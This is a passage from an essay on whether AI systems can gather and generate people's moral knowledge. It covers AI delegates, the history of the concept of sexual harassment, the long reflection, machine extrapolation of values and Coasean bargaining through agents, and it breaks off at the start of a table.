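The games for money produced a different result from the surveys. Two-hour interviews about people's lives did not help the model predict how they would treat others when it cost them money. In one of the games, the dictator game, a person receives money and decides how much to give to someone else. Across five such games, simulations that used the interviews and surveys had an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 for simulations based on basic facts and 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everybody. People's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21.

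The simulated players stayed too close to the choices that earn the most money. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people see themselves and which values they express, but not how those values affect what they do when money or reputation is at stake. Values cards have the same weakness because they also rely on what people say about their motives.

Records of choices might work better here than records of talk. Centaur, which was trained on choices, predicted behaviour in economic games that were not in its training data. Nobody has tested this by comparing the two kinds of record on the same players and games.

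### AI delegates that work from memory

An AI delegate is an AI agent that takes part in a deliberation on behalf of a particular person. Accuracy about individuals matters more for a delegate than for a poll, because a delegate contributes under one person's name. *Habermolt* describes a public website where 159 such agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 deliberations by May 2026.

Each agent interviews its user and keeps what it learns in a text file, its memory. At intervals the user chooses, the agent looks through the open deliberations and joins those it judges it knows enough about. In each one, it writes an opinion, ranks the proposed consensus statements and may add one of its own. The site selects a winning statement by the Schulze method and updates the result as opinions and rankings change. Users do not have to be present, or even know about most of the discussions their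 agents join. In principle, a town could consult all its residents on every council decision.

Opinions that the agents wrote from memory resembled one another more than opinions they wrote after interviewing their users about the topic. The researchers measured this with cosine similarity, which compares texts after a model has turned them into lists of numbers and equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction. The average similarity between opinions in the same deliberation was 0.745 when agents wrote from memory and 0.649 when they interviewed their users first. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with "Technical safety governance is".

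Agents that users ran on outside software, presumably with a wider range of models, were just as alike, at 0.747. Opinions based on longer user profiles were slightly more similar to the others (a correlation of 0.15), though people with long profiles may also be a less varied group.

The likely reason is that a profile can contain a lot about a person and nothing about the question. Suppose a profile records that a user teaches chemistry, has two children and distrusts big companies. An agent writing her opinion on who should inspect AI laboratories would have to guess, and its guess would look much like another agent's guess for a plumber in Leeds. More biographical detail, such as which school she teaches at, would not improve it. Fresh interviews changed how varied the opinions were, which suggests that the stored profiles did not already contain users' views on the topic.

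The opinions would be more varied whether users already held their views or formed them when the agent asked, so the difference does not prove that they formed them then. The teacher may have decided years ago that only the government should inspect laboratories but never been asked, in which case the interview elicited an existing view. Or she may have had no opinion and worked one out during the interview, which would be generation.

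The greater variety could have explanations unrelated to the user's views. Only 33 opinions came from interviews on the topic, and the users who chose to be interviewed may have cared more about the subject or picked more divisive subjects. An interview also gives an agent the user's own phrases to reuse, which makes the wording more varied even if the positions are the same. An agent that made up opinions at random would also produce varied ones, so variety doesn't show that an agent represents its user accurately.

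A better test would assign users to topics at random and collect three texts for each user: an opinion the agent writes from memory, two sentences the user writes without help, and the user's opinion after an interview. If the agent's opinion differs from what the user wrote without help, the profile missed a view she could already state. If her opinion after the interview differs from what she wrote before, she could say whether the interview reminded her of a view or gave her a new one.

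Users could have corrected their agents, but only 8 of the 91 who had submitted opinions through agents on the site ever revised one. Every week the site emails each user, for review, the recent action that a model picks as most likely to misrepresent them. The low number of revisions might mean that the agents were usually right, or that users ignored the emails. Correcting an agent's memory changes its future opinions but not its past ones. A correction also doesn't show whether the user is fixing a mistake or has changed her mind. A central body would want to know which, because a change of mind might mean that she had learned something.

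The evaluation of the consensus statements has a related weakness, because language models also judged how well each statement represented people. These judges read each user's profile and the opinion that the agent had written. The researchers compared ten ways of producing a statement and found that the site's own method represented the agents best but gave vague results. Asking a single model to be specific gave statements that officials could more easily act on. One judge chose the site's statement over a simple baseline in 62% of its clear verdicts, and the other did so in 93%. A high score shows that one model rated the statement as consistent with another model's account of a user, who may have seen neither the statement nor the account.

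Delegates could also contribute more than their users know. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) asks people how excited they are that an agent could "argue for their position better than they could on their own". This would help many people who struggle to write. But if the chemistry teacher's agent adds a good argument about the independence of inspectors, the council cannot tell whether it comes from her experience of school inspections or from the model. If the model supplied the same argument to a thousand agents, the council could easily count it as if a thousand people had arrived at it separately.

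When agents deliberate for their users, the users also miss the exchange that might have changed their minds. They may still learn something from reading the winning statement, but *Habermolt* leaves open whether this can replace taking part. If it cannot, delegates would help a central body collect opinions from more people but leave people with fewer conversations in which to form new ones.

### Predicting a judgment and knowing what the judge knows

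Even if models become very good at predicting what particular people would say about moral questions, they might still lack what those people know. Psychologists have had a similar argument about Centaur, which Binz and colleagues regard as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) examines the inference behind this view, that because a model reproduces people's behaviour, its workings resemble theirs. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) rejects the inference. It calls Centaur a model of behaviour without cognition, because Centaur proposes no mechanism and would probably fit any sufficiently regular data, human or not.

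Besides predicted choices, Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's uncertainty tracked how long people took to answer, and that its internal states predicted people's brain activity better after training. These findings make some resemblance between the model and people more likely, but they don't show which features of a situation each responds to.

For many purposes, a central body can use a model without knowing how it works. A hospital could do so if the model flagged frightened patients as reliably as an experienced nurse. But how the model works matters when circumstances change. Suppose patients are more often frightened at night, and the model has learned to rely on the time of day while the nurse watches patients' hands. The two will agree on most patients, but the model will miss a man who is terrified at noon because he has just overheard a doctor, and he may be the patient who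 most needs help.

Tests on unfamiliar cases can reveal such shortcuts. Centaur passed several of them, which suggests that it had learned more than surface details such as spaceships. The twins in Peng and colleagues' studies mostly failed. How much of a judge's knowledge a model has acquired is therefore an empirical question, and the answer can vary by model and subject. Anyone who argues that prediction can never amount to knowledge would have to explain what the nurse has that a model lacks when the two agree on every patient, including the unusual ones.

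Even then, the model would have copied her mistakes along with her skill. If a model predicted every decision of a prejudiced landlord, an official could use it to protect his applicants, but its predictions would not show who deserves a flat. Better prediction cannot separate the mistakes from the skill, because reproducing the landlord's prejudice counts as predicting him correctly.

People's judgments also change. In Park and colleagues' study, participants answered about one question in five differently when they returned after two weeks. The researchers reasonably treat this as a limit on how accurate any simulation could be. Some of the changes must come from slips or indifference, but on moral questions others may come from people who have reconsidered, like the participants in the kidney interviews who changed their views halfway through.

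In a more demanding test, a model would predict what people will think after they have talked a question over or lived with the result. A model that passed would help with generation, which neither a survey nor a well-kept profile can do. Researchers could start with couples expecting their first child. Before the birth, the model and the parents would both predict what each parent will consider a fair way to split night-time care of the baby. Six months later, the researchers would ask the parents what they think is fair and see whose predictions were closer.

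## How the concept of sexual harassment was formed

In 1974, many American women worked for men who touched or propositioned them. They had no common name for this, and many took it for bad luck or part of the job. Within a year, a group of women in Ithaca, New York, had compared their experiences and begun to call this treatment sexual harassment. The philosopher Miranda Fricker made the episode well known in her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*. The episode is a good test of the claim that people generate moral knowledge by using it, rather than simply storing it until someone collects it.

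### Carmita Wood and the women at Cornell

Carmita Wood started work in a nuclear physics laboratory at Cornell University in 1966 and became an administrative assistant five years later. According to *Transparency Politics and Its Limits* (Clanchy, 2023), the promotion brought her into regular contact with a distinguished professor. He brushed against her breasts while reaching for papers and made sexual gestures in front of her. The stress gave her chronic pain in one arm. She asked for a transfer, did not get one, and quit in 1974. When an official asked why she had left, she could say only that her reasons were personal, and New York State denied her unemployment benefits.

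Lin Farley, a former journalist who taught a course on women and work at Cornell, had already come across the same problem. As Baker recounts in *How Did Diverse Activists in the Second Wave of the Women's Movement* (2005), Farley found little written analysis to teach from, so in the fall of 1974 she had the women in her class talk about their own jobs. Each had left or lost a job at least once because of how men behaved towards her. Early in 1975, Wood came to Farley and her colleagues Susan Meyer and Karen Sauvigné for help. Sauvigné recalled that all the staff and students had been through something similar and had never told anyone.

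The women planned a public meeting, which they called a speak-out, and chose "sexual harassment" as the name for its subject. *Working Women Join to Fight Sexual Exploitation* (1975), a press release by Farley, Meyer and Sauvigné dated 3 April, contains one of the term's earliest printed uses. In it, Wood says that pinching, leering and propositions are as intolerable as "poor lighting, safety hazards or insufficient ventilation". The state had treated the professor's behaviour as part of Wood's private life, but her comparison presented it as a working condition, which is an employer's responsibility.

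On 4 May, 275 women came to the speak-out, and about twenty of them testified. In the transcript, Working Women United's *Speak-Out on Sexual Harassment of Women at Work* (1975), Connie Korbel says that she can't remember a job without sexual harassment, but had not realised this until she heard Farley's opening speech. She then describes a restaurant owner who made passes at her on Friday nights and later held back her wages so that she had to stay late. At the time she had told herself that you can't blame a man for trying. The bartenders also knew what he was doing, and they responded by helping her get home, pretending that a car had broken down to give her an excuse to leave.

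### What Wood already knew

Fricker uses Wood's story to illustrate what she calls hermeneutical injustice, in which people cannot make an important experience understood, to themselves or to others, partly because their group has had less than a fair share in shaping shared concepts. In *Epistemic Injustice and the Preservation of Ignorance*, Fricker (2016) treats Wood as an extreme case, a woman who could not fully make sense of her experience even to herself until she and the others found the label through dialogue. Joe, a character in Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love*, is at the other extreme. He knows that a man is stalking him, but the police form has no box for it.

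Berenstain objects in *White Feminist Gaslighting* that Fricker relied on another writer's account of Wood's state of mind instead of her own words. At her hearing, Wood called the professor a "dirty old man" and testified that he treated women as inferior beings. She had also complained to his superior before quitting. The press release supports this objection, because it attributes the word "personal" to the state's unemployment service, which also called her reasons "non-compelling". If that is right, officials at some point heard what had happened and decided that it was not a compelling reason to quit. Wood probably knew that the professor was wronging her, and her position was closer to Joe's than Fricker suggests.

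The conversations still showed the women how common the experience was. Farley told the speak-out that she would once have thought of such men as isolated individuals. The knowledge had been dispersed, since each woman knew about her own case and nobody had put the cases together. But the women could not have learned from a count of cases what kind of wrong they had suffered. The idea that it was a workplace problem like bad lighting, rather than a private one like an unhappy love affair, seems to have taken shape as they talked.

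The concept also took shape elsewhere. Paulette Barnes, a Black woman who worked at a federal agency dealing with race discrimination, had already sued under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and a court had ruled against her in August 1974. Baker argues that Black women who knew the law on racial harassment were especially quick to see sexual demands at work as discrimination. Berenstain goes further back, quoting Nancy White, who had worked for more than sixty years and told the anthropologist John Gwaltney that white men who harassed Black women knew it was wrong and did it because nobody could stop them. *Hermeneutical Dissent and the Species of Hermeneutical Injustice* (Goetze, 2018) calls it "hermeneutical dissent" when a marginalised group has its own ways of interpreting its experience that the wider society does not share.

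Concepts, like facts, can therefore be dispersed among people. A central body that lacks a moral concept may not need to wait for someone to invent it, because some people may have had it for years.

### What a survey or a consensus tool could have found

A mass survey in 1970 could have counted the incidents if its designers had known what to ask. In 1975, the Cornell group gave a questionnaire to women at the speak-out and to members of a civil service union who were unfamiliar with sexual harassment as an issue. *Women Begin to Speak Out Against Sexual Harassment at Work*, Nemy's New York Times article from that August, reports that more than 70% of the 185 respondents had experienced it. The figure is probably too high for working women in general, because women who come to a speak-out are more likely than others to have been harassed. But the union members' answers show that people could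 report the experience before they had thought of it as an issue. By 1980 the federal government was surveying its own staff. MSPB's *Sexual Harassment in the Federal Workplace* reports that over 20,000 employees completed the questionnaire, a response rate of 85%.

These surveys came after the concept, and their designers used it to write the questions. A researcher asking women in 1970 why they had left their jobs would probably have listed pay, hours, family and "personal reasons" as possible answers, and Wood might well have ticked the last. Even people looking for cases had trouble finding them. Sauvigné wrote to women lawyers and women's organisations in 1975 and got few replies. In August 1976, the Alliance Against Sexual Coercion, a group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, surveyed more than 200 rape crisis centres and working women's groups. All those that replied had received calls about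 sexual coercion at work, but none had a programme for dealing with it.

Those calls are the best evidence that AI could have helped. If the centres had kept notes, a language model could have read them all and found that hundreds of callers described much the same thing. An AI interviewer could also have asked a follow-up question whenever a woman gave "personal" as her reason for leaving a job. For this to work, the women would have had to tell a machine what they had told nobody else, which some might have found easier than telling a person and others unthinkable.

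A consensus tool's output would have depended more heavily on the question it was given. Suppose New York State had asked groups of five residents to use the Habermas Machine to decide whether people who quit for personal reasons should receive benefits. The machine would likely have produced a statement that they should if their reasons were serious. Wood might then have received her money, but the professor could have carried on as before. Clanchy suggests that a basic income would have spared Wood from explaining herself to an official, but that too could have left the professor to carry on.

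Polis might have done better. A woman could have posted that bosses should keep their hands off their secretaries, and others could have recognised their own experience in it, much as Korbel did. But men might have taken it as an accusation. If 80% of one opinion group and 30% of another had agreed, the statement would have scored about 0.24, far too low to be included in Anthropic's public constitution. An organiser who kept only the points of agreement would have discarded it, though one who read the whole map could have asked why the statement divided people.

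### A model that had read everything up to 1970

A model trained on all text up to 1970 would have had some direct accounts to learn from. In *More Slavery at the South*, a 1912 magazine article, an anonymous Black nurse in Georgia wrote that she had lost a job because she would not let her employer's husband kiss her. The training data would also have included the Civil Rights Act. If someone had asked whether the nurse's dismissal was a form of sex discrimination, a capable model could have applied the Act to her case, as Barnes's lawyers did for Barnes a few years later.

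Much else would have been missing from the written record. The women at Cornell had told nobody, so they had presumably written little down, and Gwaltney published his interviews only in 1980. The record also included the opinions of six federal district courts that ruled between 1974 and 1976 on whether sexual harassment was sex discrimination. Five ruled that it was not, on the grounds that it was a personal and isolated problem. A model that predicted the writing of its time well would have predicted those rulings. It could therefore have contained the materials for the new concept and still produced a rejection of it if an official had simply asked for a verdict.

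Researchers have begun to build models of this kind. In *ProgressGym* (2024), Tianyi Qiu and colleagues adapted 18 language models to texts from the thirteenth to the twenty-first centuries. They set three tasks for alignment methods: to keep up with values as they change, to predict the next change, and to cope with an AI system's influence on the values it learns from. One way to predict changes is to measure how values moved between earlier centuries and assume that they will keep moving the same way. This could work for a gradual trend, such as growing disapproval of cruel punishments, but it could not produce a new concept, because it extends only what someone has already decided to measure. It would also extend a trend in which values were getting worse.

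The *ProgressGym* models started from Llama 3, which was trained on modern text, so a model of the nineteenth century could draw on knowledge from the twenty-first. Newer projects avoid this by training from scratch on old text alone. Hayk Grigorian trained *TimeCapsuleLLM* on London texts from 1800 to 1875. When he prompted one version with the year 1834, it wrote of protests in London and of Lord Palmerston, and he then found that there had been real protests that year. Researchers at the University of Zurich have trained *Ranke-4B*, a family of models whose training data ends at dates between 1913 and 1946. These models are far smaller than current commercial ones, and although they show that a machine can reproduce an older view of the world, they do not show that it can move beyond that view.

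Nobody seems to have published a test of whether such a model can arrive at a later moral concept. Researchers could give a model whose training text ends in 1970 a few dozen accounts like Wood's, leave out the term "sexual harassment", and ask what the accounts have in common and who ought to do something about it. Scoring the answers would be difficult because people who already have the concept could easily read it into a vague answer about unpleasant bosses. And if the model proposed a hundred new wrongs, including harassment, someone in 1970 would still have had to pick it out.

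### If moral knowledge forms in conversation

The reply that moral knowledge is generated in use has two versions, with different consequences for AI. If conversation generates that knowledge, a central body could host the conversations, and AI-mediated deliberation might produce knowledge that no survey could collect.

The conversations in Ithaca differed from most that AI tools now arrange. The participants were women who had come to a class on women and work, and later to a meeting about harassment, rather than a cross-section of the public. Sauvigné asked the audience to listen to each speaker without challenging her, and the organisers kept the press out. In a mixed group of five where everyone had to defend their claims, someone might have suggested that the man in the first speaker's story was only being friendly, and the discussion might have ended there.

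AI could help set up conversations like the ones in Ithaca. It could detect that forty people in different towns have given similar accounts, ask whether they would like to meet, and leave them to talk. The class at Cornell brought women with similar experiences together partly by luck. Afterwards, a mediator could help the group explain its conclusions to people without that experience. This would mean giving up, at least at the start, the rule that every discussion must be representative.

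A chatbot could also talk to each person separately, and people might form views as they answer. The finding that *Habermolt*'s agents wrote more varied opinions after fresh interviews is consistent with this. But women might merely accept a term that the chatbot suggested, as participants might accept a values card. The same doubt applies to Korbel, who adopted Farley's term within minutes of hearing it. However, she then gave details from her own life that Farley could not have supplied, which is some evidence that she recognized her own experience in the term.

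Conversation also left important questions open. Farley argued that sexual harassment came from men's need to control women's labour. Freada Klein of the Alliance Against Sexual Coercion criticised her for leaving out class and race. Farley's organisation relied mainly on the law, while the Alliance doubted that the courts would help. The activists agreed that sexual harassment was a wrong but disagreed about what caused it and what should be done, and a central body would have needed to know both.

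### If moral knowledge forms in practice

According to the second version of the reply, people can't know whether a rule is good until they have lived by it and borne its results. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people should be free to try different ways of life, because only practice shows what they are worth. He called these trials experiments in living.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, in *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living* (1991), treats Mill's own youth as an experiment in living. His father brought him up on Jeremy Bentham's theory that pleasure is the only good and that pleasures differ only in amount. At twenty, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he was working for succeeded, and realised that he would not. He fell into a depression that the theory could not cure, and recovered partly through reading Wordsworth's poetry.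 He came to believe that some pleasures are better in kind than others. In Anderson's account, his breakdown counted as evidence because a rival view of the good could explain it and Bentham's could not. His depression may have had other causes, such as overwork, but it is hard to see how an interviewer could have obtained this evidence from Mill at nineteen, before the breakdown.

John Dewey applied the same idea to politics. As Gunn explains in *Getting One's Priorities Straight*, Dewey wanted citizens to treat policies as experiments for finding out which problems they shared as well as how to solve them.

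Michael Oakeshott made a different argument in *Rationalism in Politics*, an essay first published in 1947. He distinguished technical knowledge, which can be written down as rules, from practical knowledge, which exists only in use. A cookery book is no help to someone who has never been in a kitchen. Similarly, a moral code summarizes how people already live, and anyone who has only the code lacks most of what those people know. This is a good argument against treating a list of principles, such as a chatbot's constitution, as a full record of a community's morals. But it is more about whether moral knowledge is tacit than about how people generate it, and a model can learn from examples of how people treat one another instead of from the code.

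Hayek's version of the problem is harder for AI to overcome. He held that progress in knowledge depends on the freedom to do things as much as on the freedom to discuss them. Müller (2023) reconstructs the argument in *Epistemic Democracy* with an example. Three groups, with 65%, 25% and 10% of the votes, share a goal and must choose among policies A, B and C. Each group has its own reasonable way of weighing evidence. C is the best policy, but only the smallest group's method favours it. The majority adopts A, which helps a little. Although everyone has reasoned well and without bias, the society has missed the best policy and will keep missing it because no one has tried C.

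Jürgen Habermas answers that the minority can keep arguing until it persuades the majority. Müller asks where it would get the new evidence to do so. In his view, the minority needs permission to act on its own judgment, so that the others can see what happens. An AI mediator could help the groups go through the existing evidence faster and more carefully, but that evidence points to A, so the difficulty would remain.

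The later history of sexual harassment gives this version some support. The early activists thought mainly of bosses who demanded sex in return for a job or a promotion. Wisconsin's 1978 law, the first by any state, covered little else. Meanwhile, women were entering jobs that had been closed to them. American coal mines had no women miners in 1972 and 2,940 in 1979, according to federal statistics that Baker cites. In one Kentucky case, male miners stripped a woman and smeared her with grease. This differed from the activists' main concern because the men offered her nothing in return for sex and could make the job unbearable without being her bosses. Women in mining and construction pressed for a broader concept that included a hostile working environment. Michigan's 1980 law reflected this concept, and the Supreme Court accepted it in 1986. An interviewer could not have learned this from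 women miners in 1970, because there were hardly any. The episode shows that new experience can enlarge a moral concept. It is weaker evidence on whether people must live under a rule to judge it, because the women had tried out a new kind of job rather than a rule about harassment.

### Objections to the argument from practice

People have also reached good moral conclusions by argument alone. Around 1785, Bentham wrote an essay arguing that the law should not punish sex between men, since it harmed nobody. England still hanged men for it, so he had no English experiment to learn from. He did not dare to publish the essay, and it first appeared in 1978. A central body with a very good reasoner could have had that answer nearly two centuries before English law adopted it. Even Mill's crisis began with a thought experiment. He discovered that something was wrong by asking himself how he would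 feel if all his aims were fulfilled, not through a trial, though he may have been able to answer only because of how he had lived.

Practice also teaches people to put up with wrongs. A nurse told Nemy that harassment by doctors happened so often that "you accept it as an everyday thing and learn to work with it". Farley described how women learned to flirt a little and to refuse without hurting a man's pride. This was a practical skill, acquired over generations, of the kind Oakeshott admired. It helped women cope with harassment but didn't teach them that they shouldn't have to. A model that learned from what people do would have advised women to cope in the same way.

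Gunn argues that experiments cannot resolve a disagreement unless people already agree on how to interpret the results. Müller avoids this problem by assuming that everyone shares a goal, but people in moral disputes often disagree about the goal itself. After Britain freed the slaves in its Caribbean colonies in the 1830s, sugar production in Jamaica fell. Planters took this as proof that emancipation had failed, but for the many freed people who had left the plantations to farm their own land, it was a sign of success.

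A defender of central bodies can accept much of the argument from practice and reply that AI could learn from practice too. The body could let different places try different rules, interview people as they live under them, and update its answer every month, rather than asking once and ruling for good. It would have noticed the women miners' complaints far sooner than the courts did. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that a machine can never learn from practice, but it works only if the body leaves people free to depart from its current answer, since a single rule leaves nothing to compare. Also, if people follow the system's advice, their behaviour partly reflects what it has already told them, and it may mistake this for independent confirmation. *ProgressGym* makes this problem one of its three tasks.

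The body would also depend on people's willingness to report their experiences. More than half of the women in the 1975 survey who had complained through official channels found that nothing was done. Women who spoke up also risked their reputations and their jobs. A system that counted complaints would have recorded few from workplaces where women had learned that complaining was useless, and could have rated the worst of these workplaces as the best.

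## Proposals for a centrally run reflection and for decentralised bargaining

Even if AI systems could gather most of people's moral knowledge, somebody would still have to decide what to do with it. In one family of proposals, humanity works out its values together before doing anything irreversible. Another uses AI to help people settle matters among themselves, so that no central body needs most of that knowledge.

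### The long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill proposed the long reflection, a period in which humanity, safe from catastrophe, works out its values before taking irreversible steps. *What is existential security* quotes Ord's three-phase plan, in which humanity first makes the risk of extinction or permanent collapse low and keeps it low, then reflects, then works to achieve its potential. MacAskill has suggested that the reflection could last ten thousand years or even a million, which is short compared with the billions of years humanity might survive.

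The case for waiting is that people are probably making moral mistakes they cannot see. Aristotle thought hard about ethics and still defended slavery. If people settled other stars now, they could take similar mistakes with them. According to Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, MacAskill worries that the first settlers' norms and laws could determine who may use other worlds far into the future. He calls this value lock-in, the persistence of one set of values for an extremely long time.

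Ord and MacAskill would spread the thinking among many people rather than centralise it. MacAskill imagined some ten billion people debating, and he considered it reckless to tell an AI system to work out what is right and then do it. AI would supply arguments and perhaps new kinds of experience, and people would judge, at least at first. They would not have to agree in the end, since different parts of civilisation could pursue different values. MacAskill also lists a world government among the events that could lock values in.

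But the proposal needs a common rule against irreversible steps. Someone would have to enforce it for thousands of years, including against people who wanted to leave for another star in year 300, and would have to decide which steps count. A community takes an irreversible step if it lets its language die out or alters its children's genes. An enforcer that forbade one and allowed the other would be settling a moral question before the reflection had reached it. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* objects that MacAskill and his movement have claimed the authority to legislate for humanity without its consent. This objection applies to the rule against irreversible steps, though it is unfair to the proposal for more debate.

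MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a broader idea, viatopia. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines this as a stage from which a society is well placed to reach one of the best possible futures, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. MacAskill thinks a society can prepare without knowing its destination, just as a teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do with her life can still see that a good education would help. His provisional list of conditions includes very low catastrophic risk, open options, and public deliberation in which better arguments win over time.

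AI elicitation could help most with the deliberation. Interviewers could question people in every language, mediators could take one group's arguments to groups that had never heard them, and repeated interviews could show whether people who changed their minds stayed convinced. This would make moral knowledge less dispersed and help people generate it in conversation. However, someone would have to specify what makes one argument better than another. If the system promoted the arguments that changed the most minds, it would favour persuasive arguments whether or not they were sound.

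Generating moral knowledge through practice would be harder. People could continue with reversible experiments in living. But nobody can find out what life is like in a civilisation spread across many stars without building one, and the reflection postpones doing so.

People may also still disagree at the end. MacAskill has said he hopes that, if there is a correct moral view, well-informed people with enough time would converge on it. If they did not, he would be more doubtful that one exists. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* examines whether most people with power would come to understand what makes the future good and be motivated to pursue it. It reports that MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, assuming humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. He later raised this to between 5% and 10%.

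### A machine that does the reflecting

In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a version in which a machine does the reflecting. The AI would work out and act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, his term for what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". *Societal and technological progress* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) observes that sophisticated versions allow for great uncertainty about the answer and use that uncertainty to make the AI cautious.

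The proposal is to predict the moral knowledge people would generate instead of waiting for them to generate it. This would save ten thousand years, but nobody could tell if the prediction was wrong. Researchers could check a forecast of what new parents will consider fair in six months, but not a forecast of what those parents would think if they knew everything relevant, because no such parents exist. People might also reject an accurate forecast. If a devout woman learned that a better-informed version of herself would lose her faith, she might reply that this version had no right to speak for her.

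More limited ideas about letting machines decide led to a public dispute in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. Mills also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that people would want to turn life-critical decisions over to AI, but that in many cases they would want to stay in charge even if they decided worse. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke in favour of keeping people in control.

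Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reported for Newsweek that Amodei distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. Castro noted that Altman's stated position resembles Amodei's. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Mills (2026) reported that Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products.

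Amodei's stated reason for keeping governance under democratic control does not depend on the moral knowledge problem. He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy and said that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". Anyone who agrees would object to rule by a machine even if it had all the knowledge it needed. However, the line between governing and completing a task can be hard to draw. Ranking patients for a particular kidney looks like a task, but the ranking formula reflects a decision about how many years of life to give up so that older patients have a better chance, which is a question of government.

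### Bargaining through AI agents

Séb Krier's 2025 essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* proposes leaving many such decisions to the people they affect. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity. He starts from Ronald Coase's argument that if bargaining were cheap, a factory and its neighbours could settle a dispute over smoke privately, without a regulator. In practice, it costs too much to find everyone affected, agree on terms and enforce them. Krier expects AI agents that know their users well to do this for pennies.

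One of his examples is a delivery truck that has to pay residents for driving down their street. Suppose using the street saves €6 compared with a detour. Twenty-nine households would accept the fumes for 10 cents each, and the thirtieth, where a child has asthma, wants €5. The total is €7.90, so the truck takes the detour. When the child is away, that household also asks for only 10 cents, so the total falls to €3 and the truck uses the street, without anyone at the town hall needing to know about the asthma.

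Krier's proposal would thus put prices on some harms that have none today, and those prices would change within seconds as people's circumstances changed. The proposal also weakens one argument for central control. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's café model, the managers cannot work together without headquarters, but capable agents might let them.

A central body would still have to answer several difficult moral questions. One is whether residents start with a right to clean air or drivers with a right to pollute, because this determines who pays. Krier calls this a constitutional choice and would start from existing law. He would also give everyone an equal say on some community matters, whatever their wealth, so someone must decide which matters those are. Courts would enforce the contracts, and the state would forbid acts that Krier thinks no one should be able to bargain over, such as making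 a deadly pathogen.

The main objection is that people bargain from unequal positions. If the asthmatic child's parents are behind on the rent, they may ask for €2 instead of €5. The street's price then falls to €4.90 and the truck comes through, although the child's lungs are no better. Krier recognises the problem and gives the example of a poor farmer who sells pollution rights cheaply because he needs cash. He suggests vouchers so that everyone can afford a good agent, and he expects thousands of residents to form a bargaining coalition almost instantly. Vouchers would help with the worry, raised by a reader on the Cosmos Institute's site, that the rich would have better agents. But the parents would still be short of money. To keep that from lowering their price, the state would have to redistribute income or take the matter out of the market.

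Some people cannot bargain. The child with asthma depends on her parents to ask for enough. The truck's carbon dioxide will also affect people born in 2090, who have no agents and whom nobody can interview. The state could appoint an agent for them, but it would have to tell the agent what they will want and how much it may spend on their behalf. The state would then be making a moral decision for a great many people it knows very little about. The long reflection serves future generations better, since its purpose is to keep their options open.

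Tests of agent bargaining have only begun. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* describes an experiment, partly inspired by Krier, in which agents are to propose dinners and negotiate community decisions for the people at a gathering. Obadia (2026) set out a research programme for ARIA, a British public funding agency, on agents that negotiate and verify agreements for their users. Agent bargaining depends heavily on whether agents can represent people accurately, but the delegates on *Habermolt* wrote rather similar opinions when they worked from stored profiles.

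### The patchwork quilt

Leibo and colleagues, who include Krier, give a more general reason to let people settle matters among themselves. They reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that reasoning people would agree on one ethics given enough time, enough information and no bias. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. They take their own picture of moral progress from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared it to sewing together a large quilt of many colours. Members of a parliament can pass laws without sharing one another's values, as long as they follow its rules. On this view, courts, elections and habits of compromise hold a society together, and its members need not agree on much else.

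They therefore propose AI systems that know a good deal about the setting they work in and keep learning from people's approval and disapproval. Communities could adapt the systems they use, and users, developers, platforms and regulators would share authority over them. A slightly offensive joke may be fine from an assistant for comedy writers but unacceptable from one that handles technical support. Similarly, a religious school and a secular clinic could adapt the same underlying model differently, while its provider kept basic safety limits in place.

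Leibo and colleagues argue against convergence by pointing to disagreements that persist despite education, information and time to think. These disagreements are strong evidence about what to expect within a lifetime, but weak evidence about what ten thousand years of reflection would do. Leibo and colleagues also say that the question should be studied empirically. Someone who hopes for eventual agreement could accept the quilt as a way to live in the meantime.

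A more serious difficulty is that a community's norms can harm its own members. If Carmita Wood's laboratory had adapted an AI adviser to its own norms in 1974, the adviser might have told her to put up with the professor. Leibo and colleagues say that communities must respect wider constraints, and they deny being relativists on the grounds that people can rigorously study which ways of managing conflict work. But they also cite the federal government's enforcement of school desegregation after the Supreme Court's ruling in *Brown v. Board of Education* to show that a rule can hold even when people dislike it. In that case a central body was overriding local norms, and if the only aim had been to avoid conflict, leaving the schools segregated might have seemed safer. To explain why the government was right, they would need a moral standard that applied even in towns that rejected it.

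Decentralised communities might also learn less from one another than their defenders hope. Manor (2023), in *Essays on the Epistemology of Polycentricity and Democracy*, argues that freedom and learning call for different arrangements. People are freest when they can found, join and leave communities as they like. But if quiet people move to the town with strict noise rules, comparing it with the next town will not show what the rules achieved. Learning that requires some planned comparisons. Manor adds that unplanned communities have the advantage of different surroundings, which lead people to think differently. A central body could still help by arranging comparisons, even without the authority to choose the winning rule.

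### When answers have consequences

Many tests of AI elicitation asked people for views that would not bind anyone, so participants had little to gain by misleading the researchers. People have more to gain when a central body acts on their answers. Suppose a council asks five residents what percentage of its new homes should go to families who have been homeless, and one of them, Eva, exaggerates her view.

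| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Eva | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
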